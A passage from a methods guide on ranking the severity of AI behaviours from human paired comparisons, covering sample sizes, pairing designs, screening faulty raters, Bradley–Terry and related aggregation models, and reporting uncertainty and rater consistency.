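None of these experiments used descriptions of harm. They give fairly consistent evidence that comparing items produces steadier answers than scoring them, and mixed evidence that it saves time. Pairs suit long descriptions because a rater can hold two in mind, while best–worst scaling suits behaviours that fit on one line. A researcher who also wants to know how bad the top items are can add a few ratings. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines comparisons and ratings in this way, noting that ratings can be cheaper and that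 comparing two low-ranked items may be wasted effort.

### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose 300 raters each compare 30 pairs, which gives 9,000 comparisons. Spread over 276 pairs, that is about 33 per pair. Each comparison involves two items, so the 24 items share 18,000 appearances, or 750 each. If the answers are independent, the standard error of a win share *p* based on *n* comparisons is

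√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/750) ≈ 0.018

for an item near one half. The true share will usually lie within 3.6 percentage points of the measured one, and two items less than about five points apart could be in the wrong order by chance. Results for single pairs are much weaker. With 33 answers the standard error is 0.087, so a 60–40 split on one pair means little.

This is far more data than most studies collect. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale, which for 24 items means 240 at most. The earlier guidelines they list range from 10 to 41 appearances per item. That may be enough to separate the grave items from the trivial ones, but even with 41 appearances the standard error is 0.078, which is too large to put neighbouring items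 in order. Comparing groups of raters also takes more data. If 40 of the 300 raters are over 65, each item appears only about 100 times in their comparisons, and the standard error for that group is 0.05.

The standard error of 0.018 is too low because answers from the same rater are related. Someone who has lost family photos may pick the deletion every time she sees it, so three answers from her tell us little more than one. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of times one rater sees the item and ρ is the correlation between those answers. With 24 items and 30 pairs per rater, *m* is 2.5 on average. If ρ is 0.3, the standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.022. If 30 raters had each answered 300 pairs, the total would still be 9,000, but *m* would be 25 and the standard error would be 0.052. It is therefore better to recruit more raters than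 to give each rater more pairs.

Because ρ is not known in advance, researchers usually resample whole raters with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this a thousand times or more to see how much it varies. Yang and colleagues did this for the rate at which a lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers, which was 66.2 per cent, with an interval from 61.8 to 70.7. Treating their 1,530 comparisons as independent would have made the interval about half as wide.

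Reading time also limits how many comparisons each rater can make. Thirty pairs of 47-word items contain 2,820 words, which take about 12 minutes just to read. The 15-word versions take under four minutes. Friedman's respondents made 60 comparisons between risks with short names, and their accuracy did not fall between the first and last sets of questions, but longer texts will probably tire people sooner.

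### Choosing which pairs to show

The simplest method is to draw each pair at random. In a survey of this size, random pairing is fairly balanced, and nearly every item will appear between 700 and 800 times. In a small survey, it may leave an item with few comparisons, or with unusually weak opponents that would inflate its win share.

A *balanced* design prevents this by fixing the counts. Each pair appears 32 or 33 times, and each rater sees every item two or three times. With a long list, the researcher can leave out some pairs as long as the remaining ones connect all the items. If raters never compare the first twelve items with the other twelve, the researcher cannot place one group relative to the other. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category of painting, and chose them so that any two paintings not compared directly were both compared with at least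 one third painting.

*Adaptive* pairing uses earlier answers to choose the next pair. If 95 of 100 raters have judged a wrong dose worse than a reply in the wrong language, another answer adds almost no information, so the software shows items with similar scores instead. British school-assessment researchers have used the method to grade essays, and early reports claimed very high reliability from few comparisons.

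Adaptive pairing can turn chance results into apparent differences between items. If all 24 behaviours were equally bad and raters chose by tossing a coin, some items would still win their first few comparisons. The software would then match them with other early winners, so each further win would count as a win over a strong opponent, and they would seldom meet the early losers that might have brought their scores down. This would spread the scores out and raise the usual reliability figure, which compares the spread with the estimated error. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this figure can exceed 0.8, normally a good result, when the answers are entirely random.

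Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. The adaptive study had a reported reliability of 0.97, but the figure was 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays. A separate non-adaptive study had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scale agreed slightly better with examiners' marks, so the higher reliability did not indicate a more valid scale.

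*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that the team behind one adaptive system modified its algorithm in response. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and that No More Marking, the largest platform in the field, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The 2024 paper also says that current statistical corrections do not remove the bias.

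A list of 24 items does not need adaptive pairing, since collecting 33 answers per pair is feasible. For several hundred items, adaptive pairing may be worth using after a long random phase, provided that the researcher calculates reliability from the random phase alone. Win shares also no longer reflect severity under adaptive pairing, because the worst behaviours are mostly compared with each other and win about half the time. The researcher then needs a score that accounts for the strength of opponents, such as one from the Bradley–Terry model.

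### Recruiting the raters

A ranking reflects the views of the people who produced it, so the raters have to be recruited from the population the claim is about. For lay people in a country, a panel company can fill quotas for age, sex, region and education, and a screening question can remove people who work on AI. It also helps to ask raters how often they use AI, because people who take paid surveys online may well use it more than average.

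Quotas rarely work perfectly. In Friedman's sample of Americans, 53 per cent had a college degree, well above the national share. He weighted the answers by gender, race, age, income, region and party, but not by education. The imbalance seems not to have mattered much, since his findings held with and without the weights. Weighting also makes estimates less precise. If graduates make up 53 per cent of a sample and 35 per cent of the population, correcting for this raises the standard error by about 6 per cent.

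Researchers can check whether an unbalanced sample affects the ranking by computing the order separately for each group. If graduates and non-graduates give the same order, having too many graduates does not distort it. Li, Mire and colleagues found that frequent users of social media gave higher harm ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, but all the personal traits they tested together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation.

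### Faulty answers and how to find them

Take an item that honest raters choose 70 per cent of the time, and suppose that one in ten of its answers is faulty.

| Fault | Win share becomes | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicking, by people or simple bots | 68% | Failed check pairs, changed answers on repeats, impossibly short times |
| Always choosing the left item, with sides randomised | 68% | The left item wins about 55% of all comparisons |
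| Always choosing the left item, when this item is always on the left | 73% | None, because side and item are inseparable |
| A language model that always picks this item | 73% | Separate accounts with nearly identical answers and steady timing |
| An organised group that always votes against it | 63% | Losses that bunch in time or in a few accounts |

Random clicking adds noise to the ranking without favouring any item, so a researcher can tolerate a little of it. A preference for one side has the same effect if the researcher randomises which item appears on the left. With randomised sides, the left item should win between 49 and 51 per cent of 9,000 honest comparisons, and an honest rater has only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of picking the left item 25 or more times out of 30. In the painting study, each expert chose painting "A" between 52.8 and 70.0 per cent of the time. A side preference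 would produce this pattern, but so would showing the better painting as "A" more often.

Repeating some pairs shows how often raters contradict themselves. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs per expert, at least ten pairs apart, and the experts gave the same answer 78 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random answers. The second showing should swap the sides, so that a rater who always clicks left is counted as inconsistent. Lay raters have time for perhaps three repeats, which is too few to judge an individual. A rater who clicks at random will answer all three consistently one time in eight, and a careful rater who repeats 85 per cent of her answers will contradict herself at least once about four times in ten. But 300 raters would provide 900 repeats, enough for a good estimate of the group's consistency.

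Pairs with an obvious answer are better for removing individual raters. Kiritchenko and Mohammad answered 5 per cent of their items themselves and discarded all the work of anyone who matched their answers less than 70 per cent of the time. In a severity survey, such a pair might compare a fatal wrong dose with a spelling mistake. The researcher should write the checks and set the cut-off before seeing any data. A debatable check removes people with unusual values, so the remaining raters will seem to agree more than the public does.

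Some people use a tie button to avoid thinking. Zhao and colleagues' experts declared ties in between 0 and 25.7 per cent of their comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the other experts. For lay raters, it is probably better to replace the tie button with one for "I don't understand one of these", since not understanding an item is different from judging two items equally severe. If many raters press this button for the same item, its wording needs revision, while a rater who presses it for every comparison is probably not trying.

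Language models are harder to catch than random bots because they process the items and answer the obvious pairs correctly. Their answers are also consistent, so they can raise the reliability figures while pulling the order towards the model's own. There is little reason to expect that order to match a human one. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the same legal documents, its orders had an average correlation of only 0.375 with the lawyers' orders, although this is a rough measure because each task had three levels of quality. A researcher can run the whole list through several popular models beforehand and look for raters who match one of them almost perfectly. Some honest people will match too, so a match justifies checking the account's timing and written comments more closely, but not removing it automatically. Recruiting from a panel that verifies identities gives stronger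 protection.

Organised voting mainly threatens open polls, where anyone with the link can take part. Showing pairs at random weakens its effect, because a campaigner sees her chosen item in only one pair out of twelve. Suppose an item has won half of 750 comparisons, and 20 campaigners join to push it up. If each can give 30 answers, they see the item about 50 times in total and raise its win share to 53 per cent. If each can give 300, they see it 500 times and raise its share to 70 per cent. A limit on answers per person is therefore the most useful defence, as long as people cannot open several accounts. The researcher can also check whether any one account has too much influence by removing each in turn and recalculating the results. When Yang and colleagues did this with the lawyers in their study, their main result of 66.9 per cent stayed between 66.1 and 67.5. This check would not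 detect a group acting together, so the researcher should also plot each item's win share by day and by the site that sent the voters.

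## Turning comparisons into an order

The researcher needs a rule for *rank aggregation*, which means combining many judgements into one order. The common rules usually give the same order when every pair has the same number of answers and the raters broadly agree. They can give different orders when some items are compared mainly with severe behaviours and others mainly with mild ones, or when groups of raters hold different values.

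The invented results below compare the three behaviours from the section on wording: A (the break-in), B (the deleted files) and C (the false report). A hundred raters judged each of the three pairs, and one behaviour "beats" another when a rater calls it worse.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Wins out of 200 | Win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70 | 80 | 150 | 0.75 |
| B | 30 | – | 60 | 90 | 0.45 |
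| C | 20 | 40 | – | 60 | 0.30 |

### Counting wins

The simplest rule sorts the items by win share, which gives A, B, C. This is a form of the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the options and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. Someone who ranks the behaviours A, B, C gives A two points, B one and C none. Each item would win the same number of pairs with this rater, so counting wins gives the same totals as counting points. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) extends the idea to choices from larger sets by counting how often people pick each item.

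Ranking items by their share of wins requires no theory of how raters choose. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) proves that counting wins finds the top items about as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, whatever the chances of one item beating another. But *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the last item on a shortlist scores too close to the first item off it, there is a fixed chance that the count picks the wrong shortlist.

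Win share is a good choice when the design is balanced or the pairing is random, and readers can check it with a calculator.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score *s* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ))

Items with equal scores each win half the time. An item one point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time, and an item two points ahead wins 88 per cent. If we call π = *e*^*s* the item's strength, the same formula becomes πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), so the ratio of two strengths gives the odds. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the 1920s, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

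The researcher finds the scores by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the scores that make the actual answers most probable. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times that *i* beat *j*, the quantity to maximise is

log *L* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ log P(*i* beats *j*)

If all three behaviours had the same score, each of the 300 answers would have a probability of one half, and log *L* would be 300 × log 0.5, or −207.9. Raising A's score and lowering C's makes the actual answers more probable. Log *L* is highest, at −178.5, when the scores are about 1.33 for A, 0.44 for B and 0 for C. Only differences between scores matter, so the researcher can fix any one score, and here C's is set to 0. At the best fit, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so comparing the two is an easy way to check the software.

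Zermelo's method of finding the scores starts with every strength at 1 and updates them in turn, where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between *i* and *j*:

new πᵢ = (total wins of *i*) / Σⱼ [*n*ᵢⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)]

After two rounds, this gives scores of 1.11, 0.48 and 0, so it needs several more. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equation into a faster version:

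new πᵢ = Σⱼ [*w*ᵢⱼπⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σⱼ [*w*ⱼᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)]

Two rounds of this give 1.34, 0.44 and 0, close to the final values. On some of Newman's data, this method was over a hundred times faster than Zermelo's. Speed hardly matters for a single fit of 24 items, but it helps when the researcher refits the model thousands of times to estimate uncertainty.

The model's main assumption is that odds multiply. In the example, A beats B at odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, and B beats C at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A should then beat C at odds of 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, or 78 per cent of the time. The raters chose A over C 80 per cent of the time, and the fitted model spreads this small mismatch over all three pairs. The last column shows Thurstone's model, which instead assumes that raters' judgements of each item follow a bell curve.

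| Pair | Observed | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 70.9% | 70.7% |
| B beats C | 60% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| A beats C | 80% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

Researchers should compare the observed and predicted shares for every ranking they fit. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, gives a formal test. For each pair, researchers square the gap between the observed share and the predicted share *p*, multiply by the number of comparisons, and divide by *p*(1 − *p*). The total over all pairs is 0.12 here, well below the threshold of 3.84 for doubting the model with three items at the usual 5 per cent level. With 24 items and answers to every pair, the threshold is about 291. The test assumes independent answers, so it will reject sound models too often when each rater answers many related pairs.

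Bradley usually found a good fit in his work on food and consumer products. When the fit was poor, at least one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have influenced judgements whenever that product appeared. On a list of AI behaviours, the only item that mentions a child could have the same effect.

The fit fails if an item wins every comparison, because raising its score always makes the data more probable, so its best score is infinite. Newman avoids this by assuming beforehand that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This works like adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item. An item that beat an average item ten times out of ten would get odds of 11 to 1 instead of infinite odds.

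### Correcting for unequal opponents

Suppose the raters hold the same views, but the survey software shows A with B 270 times, B with C 30 times, and never shows A with C. A beats B in 189 comparisons (70 per cent), and B beats C in 18 (60 per cent).

| | Wins | Comparisons | Win share | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 189 | 270 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| B | 99 | 300 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| C | 12 | 30 | 0.40 | 0 |

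By win share, C now ranks above B, although B won most of its comparisons with C. B's share is low because nine out of ten of its comparisons were with A, the most severe behaviour, while C was never compared with A. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for which behaviours each one was compared with and restores the order A, B, C. It also predicts, without any comparisons between A and C, that A would beat C 78 per cent of the time, close to the 80 per cent in the full data.

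This prediction assumes that odds multiply, and C's place is based on only 30 answers, so the model cannot replace a balanced design. When every pair is compared the same number of times, the model always gives the same order as win share, because both orders depend only on total wins. In a survey that pairs 24 items at random 9,000 times, the two orders should differ only among items that are nearly tied. The model is worth using when pairing is adaptive, pairs are missing or the sample is small, or when the researcher wants predicted win rates to check against the data.

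### Thurstone, Plackett–Luce and Elo

Thurstone's model, described in the first section, differs from Bradley–Terry only in the curve that links scores to win rates. It uses the normal curve, so P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), where Φ is the probability from a standard normal table and scores are measured in standard deviations of the differences. In the example, shares of 70, 60 and 80 per cent correspond to gaps of 0.52, 0.25 and 0.84. Averaging each item's gaps gives scores of 0.82, 0.27 and 0. The Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.6 times as large, but the predictions are almost the same. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, and prefers his own because it has more extensions. A researcher might still choose Thurstone's model to compare a new scale with one of Thurstone's.

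The *Plackett–Luce model* handles longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the worst item from the whole list, then the worst of those that remain, and so on. In each choice, an item's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of the items still available. The strengths in the example are 3.79, 1.56 and 1, so the chance that a rater gives the order A, B, C is

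3.79/(3.79 + 1.56 + 1) × 1.56/(1.56 + 1) ≈ 0.36

This model suits surveys in which raters put several items in order. It relies on what Hamilton and colleagues call Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the odds of picking one item over another don't depend on the other items in the list. Near-duplicates break this rule. In the example, 29 per cent of raters should pick B over A. If a reworded copy of A were added to the list, the model would predict that only 17 per cent pick B from the three, but the raters who think B is worse than A would probably still pick it.

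*Elo ratings*, which come from chess, approximate the Bradley–Terry model by updating after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of each step. The expected result is 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)). If we fix C at 1,000 on this scale, the other two behaviours would have ratings of about 1,231 and 1,077.

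The order of the answers affects Elo ratings. If two items start at 1,000 and *K* is 32, the item that wins their first comparison and loses their second ends about 1.5 points below where it started, and the other ends about 1.5 points above. This is useful in chess, where recent games are better evidence of a player's current strength, but a written item does not become more severe during a survey.

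Running updates can also reduce accuracy slightly. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) had 624 online workers judge which of two passages was harder to read, and compared the results with known reading levels for 491 documents. TrueSkill, which also uses running updates, put 67.2 per cent of pairs in the right order. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 12,728 answers at once reached 68.2 per cent at its best setting. Elo is therefore mainly useful for polls that must show a live ranking, and the researcher can fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers when the poll closes.

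### Kemeny's rule

*Kemeny's rule* picks the order that contradicts the fewest answers. In the main example, the order A, B, C contradicts the 30 answers that put B above A, the 40 that put C above B and the 20 that put C above A, 90 in total. The order A, C, B contradicts 110, and C, B, A contradicts 210. No order contradicts fewer than 90, so Kemeny's rule gives A, B, C, like the other methods.

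The methods can disagree even with complete data. Suppose 60 raters rank three items A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A then beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0.

| Order | Answers contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 |
| B, A, C | 100 |
| B, C, A | 120 |

Kemeny's rule puts A first, because a majority thinks it worse than each of the others. The win shares are 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.20 for C, so win share and the Bradley–Terry model put B first. Without C, every method would have put A above B. Adding C reverses that order under win share and Bradley–Terry, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The reversal of homicide and rape in Thurstone's study could be an example of the same effect.

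Both answers are valid. Kemeny's rule follows the majority on each pair as far as it can. Win share favours B because concern about it is broader, since nobody ranks B last while 40 people rank A last. A researcher who wants to say "most people think A is worse than B" should use Kemeny's rule or just report the result for that pair. One who wants to summarise each behaviour's standing on the whole list should use win share and explain how the list was chosen.

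Kemeny's rule needs no scores and no assumption about how odds combine. It gives the most probable order if raters are equally likely to err on every pair, however close the two items are. This condition is less plausible than the Bradley–Terry assumption that raters disagree more on close pairs. Kemeny's rule also gives no distances between items, and long lists need optimisation software because they have so many possible orders.

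### Majority cycles and groups with different values

Some sets of answers have no satisfactory order. Suppose that 300 raters form three equal groups, which rank the behaviours as follows:

- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: B, C, A
- Group 3: C, A, B

Suppose three equal groups of raters compare behaviours A, B and C. Groups 1 and 3 think A is worse than B, groups 1 and 2 think B is worse than C, and groups 2 and 3 think C is worse than A. Each judgement has a two-thirds majority, but no order can satisfy all three, which is called a *majority cycle*. Each rater's answers are consistent here, and the cycle appears only when we combine the groups. A single careless rater can also give circular answers.

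Every item wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores all three equally. It predicts that each pair will split 50–50, but each one splits 67–33. The three groups' own orders tie for best under Kemeny's rule because each contradicts 400 answers, while the other three orders each contradict 500.

Hamilton and colleagues' derivation explains why the model's scores don't reveal the cycle. Reversing three answers (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) takes one win from each item and gives it another, so the totals don't change. The Bradley–Terry scores depend only on total wins and on how often each pair was compared, so they don't change either. The researcher can detect the cycle only by comparing the model's predictions with the data. In this example, Bradley's test statistic is 100, far above the threshold of 3.84.

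A milder version of this problem affects any average over groups with different values. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a study of training AI systems on people's preferences, proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people who differ in unrecorded ways amounts to a Borda count. A combined severity ranking therefore depends on how many raters each group has, much as an election depends on how many voters each group has. If group 1 in the cycle made up 40 per cent of the sample and the others 30 per cent each, the win shares of A, B and C would be 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. The published order would be A, B, C, even though 60 per cent of the raters would think C worse than A.

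A tie can hide disagreement as well. Bradley describes two tasters who compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets. Each taster made ten comparisons involving each diet. The tasters disagreed about the first diet, which won once with one taster and seven times with the other. After pooling, the three diets had 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, which suggests that diet made little difference to taste. Bradley's test for disagreement between groups detects the difference between the tasters even in such a small sample. The test fits the model to each group and to the pooled data, and checks whether the separate fits explain the answers significantly better.

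A researcher who expects groups of raters to differ should record the raters' relevant traits, fit the model separately to each group, and publish each group's order next to the combined one. If the groups disagree about the top of the list, the combined order is a compromise that few raters may agree with, and the researcher should explain this in the report.

### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

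The methods so far count every rater's answers equally, including those of careless raters who passed the checks. Chen and colleagues, who ran the reading test, propose a model called *Crowd-BT* that estimates each rater's accuracy along with the scores. Rater *k* has an accuracy η*ₖ*, the probability that she reports the true order of a pair:

P(*k* says *i* beats *j*) = η*ₖ*P(*i* beats *j*) + (1 − η*ₖ*)P(*j* beats *i*)

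If η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If η is 0.5, the formula gives one half whatever the scores are, so the rater's answers have no effect. If η is 0, the model counts each of the rater's answers as a vote for the other item. In the reading test, Crowd-BT put 69.8 per cent of pairs in the right order, against 68.2 per cent for the plain model. It helped much more in simulations with many bad raters, where it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 80 to 87 per cent when average accuracy was 0.67. Crowd-BT is still a standard baseline, for example in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

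Crowd-BT cannot distinguish mistakes from minority opinions, which is a problem for severity rankings. Suppose that 80 raters choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, while 20 raters with different values choose B over A 90 per cent of the time and disagree with the majority in the same way on every other pair. The plain win share of A over B is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Crowd-BT can fit the minority's answers with an η near 0, which reverses them and raises the estimated probability that A beats B from 0.74 to 0.9.

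We cannot tell from the data alone which side is accurate. If we reverse the order of all the items and replace every η with 1 − η, the answers are equally probable. To choose between the two orders, Chen and colleagues start the calculation with every η at 1, assuming that most raters are good. When average accuracy fell to one third in their simulations, this starting point ordered only 11 per cent of pairs correctly. Starting from each rater's answers to five pairs with known answers raised the figure to 90 per cent. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which weights individual comparisons instead of raters, likewise relies on most comparisons being reliable. Known answers can justify such an assumption for reading levels, but for severity they exist only for pairs so obvious that people with different values would agree.

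Research on labelling tasks, where people put items into categories, suggests that this is a real problem. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority. As they increased the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed, five standard methods stayed accurate about the majority's view but became less accurate about the minority's. Their model estimates a separate answer for each group. Its estimates of how often each rater answered carelessly correlated at 0.81 with the truth, against 0.58 for MACE, the closest existing method. However, its users must choose the groups beforehand, and it assumes that people within a group agree.

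*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that remove raters with unusual answers. It used two real datasets whose spammers earlier researchers had identified, including one where 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language. The methods often removed genuine raters who disagreed with others instead of spammers. Removing the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of raters worked best, and removing more than 5 per cent moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters. Most spammers' answers resembled everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so they were less random than genuine raters. In a survey of paired comparisons with randomised sides, such a person would probably always click the same side, which is easy to detect without measuring agreement.

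A short survey also gives little information about each rater. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) suggests that when data are scarce, using imprecise weights can give a worse result than using none. This is a real possibility here, because each rater gives 30 answers spread over 276 pairs.

One alternative is to weight raters by how consistent their own answers are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring people on whether their answers stay the same over time, across wordings and when the options are reordered. It treats answers that are consistent but differ from other people's as real preferences. Raters with consistent minority views would therefore keep full weight, but so would a rater who consistently misunderstands an item.

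For lay severity rankings, the safest main result excludes only raters who fail checks set in advance and weights the rest equally. The researcher can then run Crowd-BT as a comparison. If the ranking changes, the next step is to check which raters Crowd-BT gave less weight. If those raters all share a trait, or rank the behaviours in the same unusual but coherent order, the change reflects a difference in values.

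### Reporting uncertainty

If an order is published without a margin of error, readers may treat every difference in rank as real. Resampling whole raters, as described in the previous section, also gives a range of ranks for each item. The researcher records each item's rank in every resample, then reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of those ranks. It also helps to report, for each pair of items, how often one ranked above the other.

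In the main example, B would rank above C in about 99 per cent of resamples if the answers are independent. With the same percentages but only 30 comparisons per pair, this falls to about 92 per cent, and the results look like this:

| | Win share | Score | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2–3 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 2–3 |

In the smaller survey, A is the most severe, but we cannot tell from the data which of B and C is more severe. Bradley–Terry scores can also have margins of error, but these should apply to the differences between items. C's score has no margin here only because we fixed it at 0.

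With a longer list, readers will find a few groups easier to use than 24 overlapping ranges. Grouping takes care because a survey may clearly separate the fifth item from the seventh, but neither from the sixth. One workable rule is to draw a line between two groups only where every item above it outranks every item below it in at least 95 per cent of resamples. Some false separations are also likely. A list of 24 items has 276 pairs, so if all the items were equally severe, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would still find about 14 differences.

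### How few votes can change the top

Resampling shows how the result would change with a different random set of raters, but not whether it depends on a handful of particular answers. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this dependence in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* for rankings of AI models, including Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side, and publishes the scores on a scale like Elo's.

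For two items with neighbouring scores, Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. They then remove the votes that contribute most and refit the model to check whether the order changes. The method can miss some fragile results, but every change it reports is real. The table shows how many votes or matches they had to remove to change which item ranked first.

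| Data | Removed | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (chatbots that search the web) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis matches | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, one of the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence on Bradley–Terry scores. Each answer pulls on an item's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted chance of winning, so if an item has a 95 per cent chance of winning, one loss pulls its score 19 times as hard as one win. A single misclick on an obvious pair can therefore matter more than many careful answers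 on close pairs.

MT-bench was much more robust, which Huang and colleagues think may be due to its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. The gaps between the top models also matter, because two nearly level models will change places easily however many votes there are. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore better evidence that the top two models were practically tied than that the whole ranking is unreliable. Ranges based on resampling don't fully solve the problem, because in some cases they showed a single clear leader even though removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead.

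The same check is easy to run on a severity ranking. To make B and C tie in the main example, the researcher would have to remove 30 answers, a tenth of all the data, from the 60 that put B above C. If two or three answers can change which behaviour comes first, the researcher should read those answers, look at who gave them, and report the top items as tied.

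## Measuring whether raters are consistent

Raters can be consistent in three ways. One rater can repeat her answers, different raters can agree with each other, and a second group of raters can produce the same order as the first. Each needs its own measure, because a survey can do well on one and badly on another. In the main example of the previous section, 100 new raters would very probably produce the order A, B, C, but two raters picked at random would agree on a pair only 59 per cent of the time.

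### The same rater, asked twice

In their European survey, Haagsma and colleagues showed about 2,100 of the lay respondents the same pair of health states in the first and fifteenth questions. These respondents gave the same answer 75 per cent of the time when the order on screen was the same, and 73 per cent when it was reversed. Guessing would give 50 per cent. People who always click the same side would change their answer when the order is reversed, so the small gap suggests that few did this.

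A repeat rate of 75 per cent could mean that everyone has a settled view and slips 15 per cent of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.75. It could also mean that half the respondents have a firm view and the other half guess, in which case half the answers contain no information. The researcher can test which is true by repeating both obvious and close pairs, because people who guess will contradict themselves equally often on both.

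Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings have no settled opinion behind them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements.) In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as answers without an opinion and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common such answers are overall.

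They also examined the harm scores that people gave to requests in PLURIHARMS. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. On these, 71 per cent of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. Both requests used technical language, so the rater may not have realised that they asked for the same thing. The paper also gives a higher inconsistency figure, 36 per cent, but this includes four pairs of requests that ought to get different scores.

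The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of the requests. The link between inconsistency and lower scores may be partly arithmetic, because someone who scores everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A shift in the average score need not change the order of the items. Paired comparisons avoid the problem of lenient raters, but unsettled opinions still pull each item's share of wins towards one half.

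Repeating a pair, swapping its sides or rewording an item will reveal whether a rater's opinions are unsettled. These checks won't detect a rater who consistently interprets the question in a way the researcher didn't intend, for instance as asking who is most to blame. To detect this, the researcher has to ask some raters to explain their choices.

### Circular answers

A rater can contradict herself without seeing any pair twice. If she judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, her answers form a *circular triad*, and no ranking fits all three. The pattern is the same as the majority cycle in the previous section, but it comes from one person's answers.

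Suppose she compares every pair among A (the break-in), B (the deleted files), C (the false report), D (an assistant that states the wrong dose of a medicine) and E (a chatbot that invents a source).

| Behaviour | Judged worse than | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| D | A, B, C, E | 4 |
| A | B, E | 2 |
| B | C, E | 2 |
| C | A | 1 |
| E | C | 1 |

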